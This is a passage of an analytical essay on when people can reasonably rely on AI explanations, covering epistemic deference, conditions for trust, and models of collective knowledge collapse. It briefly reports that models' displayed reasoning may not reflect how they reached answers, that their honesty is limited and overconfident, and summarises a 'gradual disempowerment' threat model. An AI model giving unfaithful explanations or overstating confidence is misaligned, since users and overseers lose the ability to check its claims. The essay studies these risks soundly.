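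The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates this kind of understanding with the fact that two even numbers always add up to an even number. Anyone can see the pattern by trying a few sums. Someone who notices that even numbers split into twos with nothing left over knows why it holds. They can also apply the idea to a similar case, in Hills's sense, and work out that two odd numbers add up to an even one because the two leftovers form a pair.

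In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two things people want from a proof: logical correctness, which a machine can check without understanding anything, and intelligibility, meaning ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and reuse. Correctness used to come with some intelligibility, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first understanding some of what made the theorem true. AI has removed that guarantee. They add that intelligible ideas without a complete proof can also hold a field back, so they are not asking mathematicians to choose insight over certainty.

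In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who mastered the paper could therefore be sure the theorem is true but understand an argument that no computer has checked. Chatbot users can be in a similar position when an answer is right for a different reason than the one the chatbot gives.

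The declaration is good evidence of what mathematicians value, though they also have careers to protect. It is weaker evidence of what other people value. Understanding is much of the point of mathematics, but someone who asks about her bank mostly wants her money to be safe. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the signatories see their situation as an early example of what other professions and society will face. That is plausible for professions whose members have to build on each other's ideas, but less so for the many questions that people ask once and then forget.

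De Toffoli and Duede expect future AI systems to write proofs that are both correct and intelligible. This would address the complaint about impenetrable proofs, but mathematicians would still have to study the intelligible ones. The medal winners think understanding always takes time and contact with other people.

### Which explanations are worth building

People who want their own explanations have to choose which ones to build. Saving time is rarely a good reason to build one. Suppose it takes half an hour to learn how digital signatures work and one minute to ask a chatbot whether the latest attack matters. The HAWK reader would make up the half hour only after 30 attacks, and by then she would probably have forgotten what she learned.

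A better reason is that some explanations help people judge other explanations. Lynch's example is an apple farmer who can judge another farmer's advice by working out what would follow from it. If a chatbot told the HAWK reader that an attack on signatures had exposed her old emails, she could object that signatures prove who sent a message and don't hide what it says. Hardwig would reply that laypeople can't tell their good objections from their bad ones, and he would be partly right even here, since an attacker who can forge the signature on a software update might install a program that reads her emails. Her objection is still worth making because it leads her to ask how the emails were exposed, which makes her less likely to accept a false claim.

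This favors learning explanations that apply to many claims. Knowing what a signature does helps you understand every attack on a signature scheme, while knowing about the symmetry in HAWK's grids helps only with HAWK. For most people, it makes sense to learn the first and take the second on trust.

People may also need to act when their tools fail. KCRW's *In the Digital Age, We Know More but Understand Less* describes the thought experiment that Lynch's book *The Internet of Us* starts from. Generations of people come to depend on brain implants that answer their questions, and then every implant crashes. Until the crash, they could pass most of Hills's tests by consulting the implant, so it would be hard to tell what they had lost.

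Real failures are usually smaller and often harmless. The HAWK reader can wait until tomorrow if her chatbot goes down. A nurse whose patient reacts badly to a new drug can't wait, so she needs to know beforehand how the drug works. The argument is strong for explanations a person would need in a hurry, and most people would need only a few that urgently.

Relying on AI is hardest to justify in public decisions. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary, warns that handing complex thinking to language models could weaken people's part in democratic decisions. It contrasts the models with calculators, whose rules anyone can look up. Mathematical results from the same year have refuted the commentary's doubt that the models can find novel solutions, but its worry about democracy doesn't depend on that doubt, because better models give citizens more reason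 to hand over their thinking.

Suppose a parliament is debating whether to make banks adopt quantum-resistant digital signatures by 2030. A voter can take experts' word for how soon quantum computers will threaten the current ones. But whether to pay now for protection later depends partly on her values, and to decide, she needs to know roughly what the money buys, though not the mathematics behind the new signatures.

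She may also have to give other people her reasons. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argued that someone who accepts a moral view only because a reliable person told them so is badly placed to justify it to others. The same goes for a voter who can only report what her chatbot recommended, especially if her neighbor's chatbot recommended the opposite. But one vote rarely decides anything, so she gains little herself from working out a view, and she could reasonably limit this effort to the few public questions she cares about most.

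## The case for deferring only under conditions

A voter who works out her own view on a few public questions still has to take somebody's word on nearly everything else. Some philosophers accept this but think she should take an AI's word only when certain conditions hold. It is hard to find conditions that rule out bad sources without ruling out almost every source people have.

### Lange's total evidence view

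Lange thinks a person should add an AI's answer to her own reasons, not replace them with it as preemption requires, and give it a lot of weight if the system has proved reliable. This is the total evidence view, and he turns it into a rule. She should defer to a proven AI by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
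- An equally reliable human or AI disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Suppose the HAWK reader asks a chatbot on July 30 whether HAWK is still in NIST's contest. The chatbot relies on an out-of-date report and says yes, but she has already seen the designers' announcement that they have withdrawn it. Suppose also that the chatbot is right about such things 90% of the time, such announcements are right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Under strict preemption, she would set the announcement aside and be 90% sure that HAWK is still a candidate. If she starts from even odds and weighs both sources, the probability that HAWK is out is (0.99 × 0.1)/(0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9), or about 92%.

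Few preemptionists would tell her to ignore the announcement. Grundmann's version, for example, doesn't apply to people who hold evidence the expert lacks. And if her only reason for doubt were an alarming headline that the chatbot had also read, both Lange's rule and Grundmann's would require her to defer. The two views differ more when an answer sounds absurd. Grundmann wouldn't let a patient use her own medical reasons to reject a doctor's authority. Lange wants people to keep weighing their own reasons, so the HAWK reader could still object that an attack on signatures wouldn't expose her old emails.

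One of Lange's three arguments for his view is that experts who have to watch for an AI's mistakes will keep the skills they need to spot them. This matters more to a cryptographer than to the HAWK reader, who has no such skill to lose. Whether watching is enough to preserve a skill is an empirical question. Lange also argues that his view gives people a reason to oversee AI that doesn't depend on morality or politics. When HAWK is in the contest according to one report and out according to another, somebody has to notice the conflict and resolve it.

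Finally, he argues that the view explains why mistrusting an AI can be reasonable. Someone who doubts a system with no track record is responding sensibly to the evidence, and needn't be hostile to technology. That is true, but preemptionists can say the same, since they don't regard an unproven system as an authority either.

Lange concedes that few current systems would qualify for deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, regular checks of that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when one of his four situations arises. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come close. A general chatbot has no particular field, so if the HAWK reader applied his rule strictly, she would hold back on almost everything she asks. It makes more sense to relax the rule but keep the idea of weighing, because an answer from an unproven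 source is still some evidence, though weaker.

### Deferring without trusting

Relying on a source is different from trusting it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that philosophers often think trust holds only between persons. A commuter relies on a bus timetable, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues, in *Human-Like Epistemic Trust*, examine the conditions for trusting someone as a source of knowledge and find them problematic when applied to psychotherapy chatbots.

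Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, accepts that such trust is out of place but points out that patients will treat what a chatbot tells them as reasons anyway. He argues that they can still defer rationally if they weigh its answers according to its demonstrated reliability and the context. He thinks preemption, in which a patient replaces her own reasons with the chatbot's, is especially bad in therapy because she gets no practice in the self-knowledge and reflection that therapy is meant to develop.

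Lange leaves open whether this kind of deference stays calibrated. People tend to treat chatbots more like persons the longer they talk to them, and their deference may gradually become something like trust. Suppose the HAWK reader checks her chatbot's first ten answers in January, finds them all correct, and stops checking. By December she has asked it 300 questions and feels sure of it, but her evidence is still those ten answers, perhaps from a model the company has since replaced. That evidence was never strong, because a source that is right only 80% of the time would get ten in a row right about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

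### What Marchal and colleagues ask of AI

Lange's rule leaves most of the work to the user, while Marchal and colleagues put more of it on developers and institutions. They want AI systems to have three properties that outsiders can verify, starting with competence. Experts should test a system for specialized work against agreed thresholds in that field before developers release it. The system should be able to separate established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists. It should also recognize when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite loud dissenters.

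An AI's answers also have to stay accurate as the facts change. Most tests of factual accuracy use fixed sets of questions, so they can't measure whether a system updates answers that have gone out of date. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, an AI that learns there is a new pope, Leo XIV, should update what it says about the Catholic Church's views. Similarly, a chatbot that learns of HAWK's withdrawal should stop suggesting it to companies that want a signature scheme still in NIST's contest.

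The second property is falsifiability, which means the system states its claims in a way that lets people show them to be wrong. It should be able to list its evidence, explain how it vetted its sources and weighed conflicting ones, and say what would make its conclusion wrong. "Your bank is safe because no bank ever used HAWK" is fairly easy to falsify, since finding one bank that had used it would refute the reason, while "Your bank is probably fine" gives the reader nothing specific to check.

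The reasoning a model displays, however, may be a plausible story about an answer it reached in some other way. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that research on models' inner workings will help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* recommends discouraging people from asking models for their reasons at all, citing evidence that even an explanation with random content can make people trust an answer. A reader can't check a model's story about its own thinking. But she can still use some explanations without knowing how the model produced them, because she can check the claims they contain, such as a claim that a bank used HAWK.

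The third property is that the system behaves honestly and humbly, including by admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its claims when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues judge this by what a system does, so they don't need to settle whether it has beliefs. They reported in March 2026 that even the best models' honesty was still somewhat limited and brittle, and that models tended to be overconfident.

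Marchal and colleagues want provenance systems built around the models to record where information came from. Each AI agent would carry a credential that could state its owner, its version and the main data behind it. Agents would log what they asked each other, and cryptographic signatures would show who made a piece of content and with what tools. They acknowledge that such records don't show whether the content is true, that the records could help governments or companies spy on people, and that the system would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

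They haven't tested the framework, and they work for a company that would have to meet its standards. They do call for independent benchmarks, without which a user would have only the developer's word that its system was competent and honest.

### Speaker, instrument or relay

The checks a person should make also depend on what kind of thing an AI explanation is. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) contrasts a thermometer with a person giving information. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated. With a speaker, they also ask whether she is sincere and in a position to know, and they can challenge her and accept her corrections.

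If a chatbot is a speaker, its explanations are testimony, and a listener needs grounds for thinking it both competent and sincere. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, lists three things philosophers commonly require of anyone who testifies: they must intend to tell the listener something, be responsible for its truth, and be the kind of being one can trust. He argues that, on the usual view, chatbots meet none of these requirements. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) called their output "fake testimony" because it imitates an act of communication. But the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots such as Claude have minds and really do tell people things, according to the program of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026).

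If a chatbot is an instrument, its sincerity doesn't matter, and Freiman describes several accounts of what matters instead. Keith Lehrer holds that a person must have good grounds for accepting that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to answer objections to it. Ernest Sosa holds that those grounds build up as the instrument keeps proving right. Freiman objects that such accounts were made for fuel gauges and indicator lights, and assess the device but not what a sentence says.

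A more practical problem is that a fuel gauge measures one thing, while a chatbot answers questions on many subjects. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take, so its owner soon learns to allow extra time. But someone who finds that a chatbot is right about recipes learns little about how reliable it is on lattices, and may never find out if it was wrong about HAWK.

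On a third account, a chatbot relays what human experts have said. Edward Mark set out four requirements for this in a talk at the UC Irvine conference. There must be an authority on the subject, the authority must have asserted the claim, the AI must report that assertion reliably, and the person must have good reason to believe that it does. For example, if a chatbot passes on what HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas said about whether people can still use the scheme, the HAWK reader can check the report against his words.

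The relay account works less well when no expert has addressed the question. Experts may not have commented on her bank, so the chatbot has to combine what they say about HAWK with what it knows about the bank. *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, an Alignment Forum post from the time of the model Claude 3, suggests that a model answering immediately draws on human answers in its training text, whereas if it reasons step by step first, the steps are more likely to determine the answer. The more a model reasons, the less its answer resembles a relay of what experts have said, and Claude Mythos Preview had no expert's statement to pass on when it found the attack on HAWK.

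A writer in Communications of the ACM considers a looser standard, "true according to lots of people who know," which is roughly how people think of dictionaries. That standard would work for an explanation of digital signatures, but not for a discovery that only a few people have examined.

John Greco, another speaker at UC Irvine, suggested that different accounts may suit different technologies. Different accounts may also suit different questions to the same chatbot. Freiman proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs," but Bell doubts that new labels help anyone decide when to rely on AI. He recommends treating an AI like a human witness, without claiming that it is one, and noticing where the comparison fails. This is sensible advice because users already know how to question a person. All three accounts lead users to ask whether the chatbot is reliable on the question at hand.

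### Whether an authority must know causes or answer for its claims

Some philosophers think reliability isn't enough. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that a doctor's authority comes from a scientific method that tries to establish why treatments work. Machine learning finds statistical patterns without establishing causes, so they conclude that medical AI should be a tool for doctors and not an authority over them.

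Kerasidou and Kerasidou discuss a reply from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilize moods without knowing why it works. If doctors can rely on results they can't explain, it seems unfair to require more of an AI. They answer that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps, for example through randomized trials, rather than just accepting them. This answer defends medicine's aims, but a patient choosing between two diagnoses today may reasonably care more about which is likelier to be right.

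The objection is also stronger against a system that only labels scans than against a chatbot that explains things. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to language models, listing causality as one of seven ways their text differs from human judgment. But in HAWK's case, a model identified the symmetry that weakened the scheme, and the designers confirmed the attack. However the model reached it, the explanation was good enough for experts to act on.

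Another objection concerns accountability. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as a commitment that the speaker has to defend. They argue that a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible, and that its output justifies a belief only if people vouch for it. They compare the machine to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot isn't committed to anything.

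The parrot also shows that the objection has limits, because its squawks are evidence if they are reliable, even though the listener is responsible for relying on them. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can sometimes vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works, if somebody with a record of sound judgment has watched it prove reliable over time. HAWK's designers vouched for the attack when they confirmed it, but the Claude-written summary of the attack came with a warning about errors, so a reader couldn't assume that anybody vouched for every sentence.

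### Six conditions for accepting an explanation

These arguments suggest six conditions under which a person can reasonably accept an AI's explanation without working it out:

1. The AI is reliable on this kind of question, and not just on average.
2. The person's trust rises and falls with that reliability.
3. The person, or somebody she has reason to rely on, can check the answer.
4. The AI discloses how uncertain the answer is and any stake its developer has in it.
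5. The answer is good enough for what is at stake, including how hard a mistake would be to undo.
6. The person doesn't need to have the skill or understanding herself.

Accountability falls under the third condition, because a person who vouches for an answer has ideally checked it or the system behind it. Under the fourth condition, when somebody asks about HAWK, Claude would have to mention that its developer announced the attack.

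The fifth condition determines how strictly to apply the others. Suppose a chatbot that is right 95% of the time tells the clinic owner to replace her computer system for $4,000. If a wrong answer would waste all that money, accepting the advice unchecked would lose her $200 on average (5% of $4,000), so a $30 call that would settle the matter is worth making. If she could return the system for a $100 fee, her average loss would be only $5, which is less than the price of the call.

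The sixth condition can rule out deferring even to a perfect source. A student who has to explain digital signatures in an exam gains little from a correct answer she can't reproduce.

The table applies the conditions to a settled mechanism, a recent event and a contested forecast.

| Condition | How does a digital signature work? | Is HAWK still in NIST's contest? (asked on July 30) | When will quantum computers be able to forge banks' current signatures? |
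|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Probably high, because many good sources agree | Lower, because some reports are out of date | Unknown, because nobody can score the answer yet |
| Responsive trust | Can be high if earlier answers of this kind held up | Should drop because the news is so recent | Should stay low, however good the AI is at explaining signatures |
| A way to check | A textbook | The designers' announcement | Experts' reasons, but not the outcome |
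| Disclosure | Any simplifications | The date of the newest source, and any conflict between sources | The range of expert opinion, and who profits from an early or late date |
| Stakes | Low for most people | Low for a bank customer, high for a company about to adopt HAWK | High for a bank or a parliament, and slow to undo |
| Skill | Necessary for a student or a security engineer | Rarely necessary | Necessary in outline for people who decide or vote on the response |

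Most people can simply accept the AI's explanation of signatures. They can accept its answer about the contest provisionally if it comes with a date, but a company about to adopt HAWK should read the original announcement.

The forecast is different because the experts disagree, which is one of Lange's reasons for not deferring. If a chatbot gives only one year, the reader has no good reason to believe it. She could still accept the chatbot's account of what the experts think and why they disagree, because she can check that against what they have written. A bank can't wait for them to agree, though, so it has to plan for a range of dates.

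### Whether the list asks too much

Hardly anybody will go through six conditions before asking about a headline, and Lange calls his account demanding in practice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries take even the easy step of clicking a link to check them against the source. A far higher share of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they did this with chatbots, though the two figures cover different products.

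Most questions don't need much checking. Someone who asks about HAWK out of curiosity loses almost nothing if the chatbot is wrong, so she can accept a fairly reliable answer. She needs to be careful only when she is about to spend money, give advice or do something she can't undo. Even then, the most useful check may be a single question, such as how recent the chatbot's newest source is.

Other people can also do much of the checking. Patients don't test their doctors before an appointment, because medical schools and licensing boards have already done so. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set similar thresholds for AI. They also want screens to show whether a statement rests on expert consensus or on a few blogs. If independent testers published how often each chatbot was right about events of the past week, a reader could meet the first condition by looking up a number. Without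 such institutions, she has to rely on her own limited experience of the chatbot, and how well laypeople judge from that is an empirical question.

The conditions are also better used to compare AI with other sources than as a pass mark for AI alone. The clinic owner's alternative to the chatbot may be a vendor who earns a commission and discloses nothing. If the chatbot does better than the vendor on most of the six conditions, she has good reason to give its answer more weight, even though it falls short of what Lange would require of an authority.

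## The case that reasonable individual deference can erode shared knowledge

The clinic owner may be right to believe a chatbot over a vendor, and so may everyone else in her position. Together they can still leave less for the next person to learn from, because working out an answer often produces things that other people use, while accepting one usually doesn't.

### What people leave behind

A reader who noticed that SC Media's brief still listed HAWK as a candidate after its withdrawal might have told the editor, corrected a Wikipedia article, or asked about it on a forum where later readers and chatbots could find the reply. If that reader had instead asked a chatbot and believed its answer, they would have left no correction or discussion for others to find.

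Economists call this kind of side effect on other people an externality, and *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a theory on it. In one example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug. Her reward is that her own system works again. If she also writes up the problem on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, most of the benefit goes to strangers. People therefore do less of this than would be best for everyone, even without AI. An engineer whose AI fixes the bug has no solution of her own to write up.

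### How better advice can destroy knowledge

In the model, people in successive groups each need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how digital signatures work, is the same for everybody. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as which signature scheme the clinic's computers use. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because the name of the scheme doesn't help an owner who doesn't know what a signature scheme is.

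The model treats both kinds as numbers that people estimate. It measures knowledge by the precision of the estimate, which is one divided by its variance. In simplified notation, these are the quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| X | Precision of the community's general knowledge | Changes over time |
| e | Effort a person puts into learning | Each person chooses it |
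| A | Precision of the AI's advice about a person's situation | 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 |
| s | Precision of what people know about their situation to begin with | 1 |
| p | How much a unit of effort teaches people about their own situation | 4 |
| q | How much a unit of effort by everyone adds to general knowledge | 1,000 |
| d | How much the world changes from one group to the next | 0.2 |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 1.2 |

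An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. With precision x, the chance of that is C(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives 68%, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. The rest of the model is as follows:

- A person's precision about their own situation is Y = s + pe + A.
- They choose the effort that maximizes C(X) × C(Y) − e^α/α, which is the chance of getting both things right minus the cost of the effort. (The original also lets general knowledge be worth something alone.)
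- The next group inherits general knowledge with a precision of 1/(d + 1/(X + qe)).

The externality, the term qe, is the contribution people make to general knowledge when they study their own situation. No single person's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so nobody considers it when choosing how hard to study.

Better AI advice makes people more likely to be right about their own situation today. It also gives them less reason to study, because extra precision helps less when they already have a lot of it. They study less, so the next group inherits less general knowledge. That group then has even less reason to study, since specific knowledge is useful only in combination with general knowledge.

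Whether general knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. This elasticity of effort, ε, equals 1/(α − 1) in the model. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X². The return to effort is proportional to √X, so people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, their effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing. If ε is below 4, even a small stock recovers, though a better AI still lowers the level it reaches.

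A community with an elasticity above 4 can keep its general knowledge if it starts with enough and the AI isn't too precise. Once the AI's precision passes a certain level, that knowledge collapses no matter how much the community had at the start.

### A small numerical version

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values above are only illustrative. They imply an elasticity of 5. General knowledge eventually settles at these levels:

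| AI precision | Effort | General part right | Specific part right | Payoff (chance of both, minus cost of effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.106 | 97% | 77% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 94% | 85% | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.0005 | 75% | 89% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 0 |

An AI with a precision of 1 helps people. They study less than a tenth as much as before, but they pool what they learn so well that general knowledge barely declines. With a precision of 1.5, they know more about their own situations but get the general part wrong a quarter of the time, which leaves them worse off than they would be without AI.

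The collapse in the last row takes a while and follows an initial gain. If an AI of precision 2 arrives in a community that had no AI, the first group's payoff is 0.89, higher than in any row of the table, so researchers who studied only that group would find nothing wrong. The fifth group's payoff is 0.65, which is worse than without AI, and the eleventh group's is 0.50.

The model implies a drastic remedy, which MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government ordering a medical chatbot to give worse advice. They prefer better ways of pooling what people learn. This always helps in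 the model, but once the pool is very large, making it ten times larger raises the AI precision at which collapse becomes certain by only about 0.9 with these values.

### Losing the rare views

A society can also know a lot while losing variety in what it knows. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated 25 people who repeatedly chose whether to investigate something fully, use a cheaper AI version, or do neither. In the model, the truth is a bell-shaped spread, with common views in the middle and rare ones at the edges. A full investigation can turn up any of these views, but the AI returns only those near the middle and leaves out more than 40%. Public beliefs are built from the 100 most recent findings. When the AI version was 20% cheaper, public beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth than when the AI had no price advantage.

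In HAWK's case, the common view in July was that AI had beaten the experts. Leiden University gave a less common account, in which its researchers had been one small step away. A reader who gets only the common account has no reason to look for the other one.

Peterson's simulated people do have a reason to look for rare knowledge, because they earn more by correcting public beliefs, and that knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. If they notice this quickly, they limit the damage. The loss keeps growing only when each new generation mistakes current public beliefs for everything there is to know. The simulation assumes that AI answers are narrow, and an AI that covered views out to two standard deviations from the mean did very little harm. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how much real chatbots leave out.

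### Many people, few models

Suppose three friends each consult a different source that is right 90% of the time, and go with the majority. If the sources' errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three instead ask the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time, and get the same answer, they are all wrong 10% of the time. Each friend's source is as reliable as before, so none has much reason to switch, but they can no longer catch a mistake by comparing answers. Grundmann's 1,000 laypeople could outweigh an expert only because they reached their answers independently.

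*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that a few language models could become a central distribution system for knowledge, giving their owners influence over what people think about as well as what they believe. In a related mathematical result, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing specialized systems, trained on local or topic-specific data, with one global system makes people's learning worse on at least one subject.

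Models also increasingly learn from text that AI wrote. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of US news articles. In what researchers call model collapse, models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarest parts of the original data first. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a similar narrowing without retraining, when a model looks up documents to answer a question and finds its own earlier answers. A person who uses a chatbot's list to write an article on the best films could contribute to the same problem, and an AI detector wouldn't flag the article.

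*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects this to Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning firsthand, so copying spreads until much of what people copy is out of date, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody copied. In a simulation the paper discusses, Collins and colleagues found that the paradox holds when people can also learn from an AI, but disappears when people relearn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This is encouraging for programmers, whose code stops working when an answer is wrong, but less so for the HAWK reader, who gets no such signal.

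### Losing influence

Institutions might also stop needing people to understand things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human labor and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they can work, but it would have less reason to listen to them if its revenue came from AI companies instead. Because businesses and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing it.

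For the parliament debating quantum-resistant signatures, this would mean that officials and voters kept their formal powers but relied on AI to tell them what they were deciding, so consulting them would eventually serve little purpose.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, which it says share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The Acemoglu model gives a reason to question this, because in that model the AI's advice becomes useless as human knowledge disappears. The danger that society loses its knowledge and the danger that people lose power to AI partly exclude each other. If AI still depends on what people know, institutions have a reason to keep people learning. If it doesn't, society's stock of knowledge could survive even if people stop learning, but few people might understand it or have a say in how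 institutions use it.

### What the models leave out

In the basic Acemoglu model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption no longer holds, since AI found the symmetry in HAWK and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when AI does add to general knowledge, that knowledge never falls to zero, but better personal advice still lowers it.

Lower general knowledge doesn't have to leave people worse off. If the AI of precision 2 that wiped out general knowledge in the example also adds a tenth as much to the pool as people did before AI, general knowledge settles at 95%, slightly below the 97% without AI, and the payoff is 0.87 instead of zero. A small contribution from AI is enough to reverse the conclusion. But the contribution has to be genuine, which Acemoglu and colleagues expect mainly where a computer can check the result, as with proofs and code.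 There is no such check for whether a new law will work.

The model also assumes that everyone is alike. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that it leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change its results on stability. The numerical example supports her. If one person in 13 kept studying as hard as people did before AI, perhaps from curiosity or because their profession required it, general knowledge would stay at about 94% even with the AI that otherwise destroys it. This would require them to keep sharing what they learned and others to replace them when they retired.

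AI can also make knowledge easier to find and to contribute. A reader who would never have found a cryptography forum can ask a chatbot what its members know, and someone who writes English poorly can use one to draft a clear bug report. These effects amount to a larger pool in the Acemoglu model, so they work against the collapse.

### What has happened to public contributions

People have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. They asked 2.18 million in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The July 2026 count of 1,442 is 99.3% below the peak month in 2014. AI can't explain the whole decline, because the annual count had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many users had complained of hostile moderators. But the decline became much steeper after OpenAI released ChatGPT in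 November 2022. A study that Kallel and El Louadi cite found a drop of about a quarter within six months, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

Losing questions matters less if they repeated old ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI to grade a sample of 54,600 questions about Python programming. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The losses were concentrated in popular topics, where AI had plenty of old answers to learn from.

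Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but advanced questions can make up a bigger share of a much smaller total and still decline in number. If the whole site followed the same pattern, advanced questions fell from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. The easy questions may also have sustained the site, since a researcher quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* says routine questions are what generate traffic.

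AI is hard to separate from other causes of decline on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site where developers discuss the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to 13. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that the site's most established users had begun to leave earlier. They wrote 54% of accepted answers in 2020 and 11% in 2022.

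By contrast, English Wikipedia's long-term trends show little evidence of change from generative AI, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), which examined edits up to July 2025. Some of those trends were already poor, with a shrinking core of editors doing more and more of the work to run the site. PPC Land reports that human visits fell by 8% in a year, which could eventually mean fewer new editors.

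The contrast makes sense if effort is more elastic on Stack Overflow than on Wikipedia. People ask on Stack Overflow because they need an answer, so a chatbot can replace the visit. Most Wikipedia editors write because they want to, and a chatbot doesn't remove that motive.

AI has added to public knowledge on Korean Wikipedia, whose community built WikiVault, an AI tool used mainly to translate English articles. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months, but they produced 11% of new articles and 27% of all added content. The tool brought knowledge from a large community into a smaller one, although it also imported English Wikipedia's choices about what to cover and how. The editors wrote faster than the community could review, so the community eventually limited the tool's use.

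Most of WikiVault's users were experienced. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), based on interviews with 16 editors who had used AI, found that newcomers struggled to make AI output fit Wikipedia's unwritten norms. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block AI-written content. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), which simulates people and AI sharing one archive, gives some support to such strict rules. In its simulations, stricter checks on what entered the archive prevented most collapses, but moderate amounts of AI text did no lasting harm as long as people also studied for themselves.

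### What a collapse would look like

Falling question counts alone don't show that knowledge is collapsing. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. The knowledge would still exist, but strangers couldn't use it, and perhaps only the companies that run the chatbots could pool it.

New programming tools would be a good test, because their users have mostly asked chatbots about them and left little public discussion. If chatbots explain a tool released in 2026 worse than earlier chatbots explained the new tools of their day, even though the models have improved, the missing discussions matter. If chatbots explain it just as well by reading its code and documentation, the decline of Stack Overflow has done less harm than it seems.

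Researchers also need to measure the elasticity of effort, which Kallel and El Louadi think is possible with field data. The threshold of 4 is high, because it means people study about a third less when studying becomes 10% less rewarding. Programmers with an urgent bug might respond that strongly, but doctors who have to pass exams probably wouldn't. The mechanism behind the collapse would fail if people regularly spent the time AI saves them on harder problems and published what they found.

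## Whether repeated reliance weakens people's own explaining

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people study less when AI gives them better answers. If that is true of the HAWK reader, and she asks a chatbot about every new attack, she could get worse at explaining attacks herself, whatever happens to the rest of society. The argument that she will is a chain of five claims:

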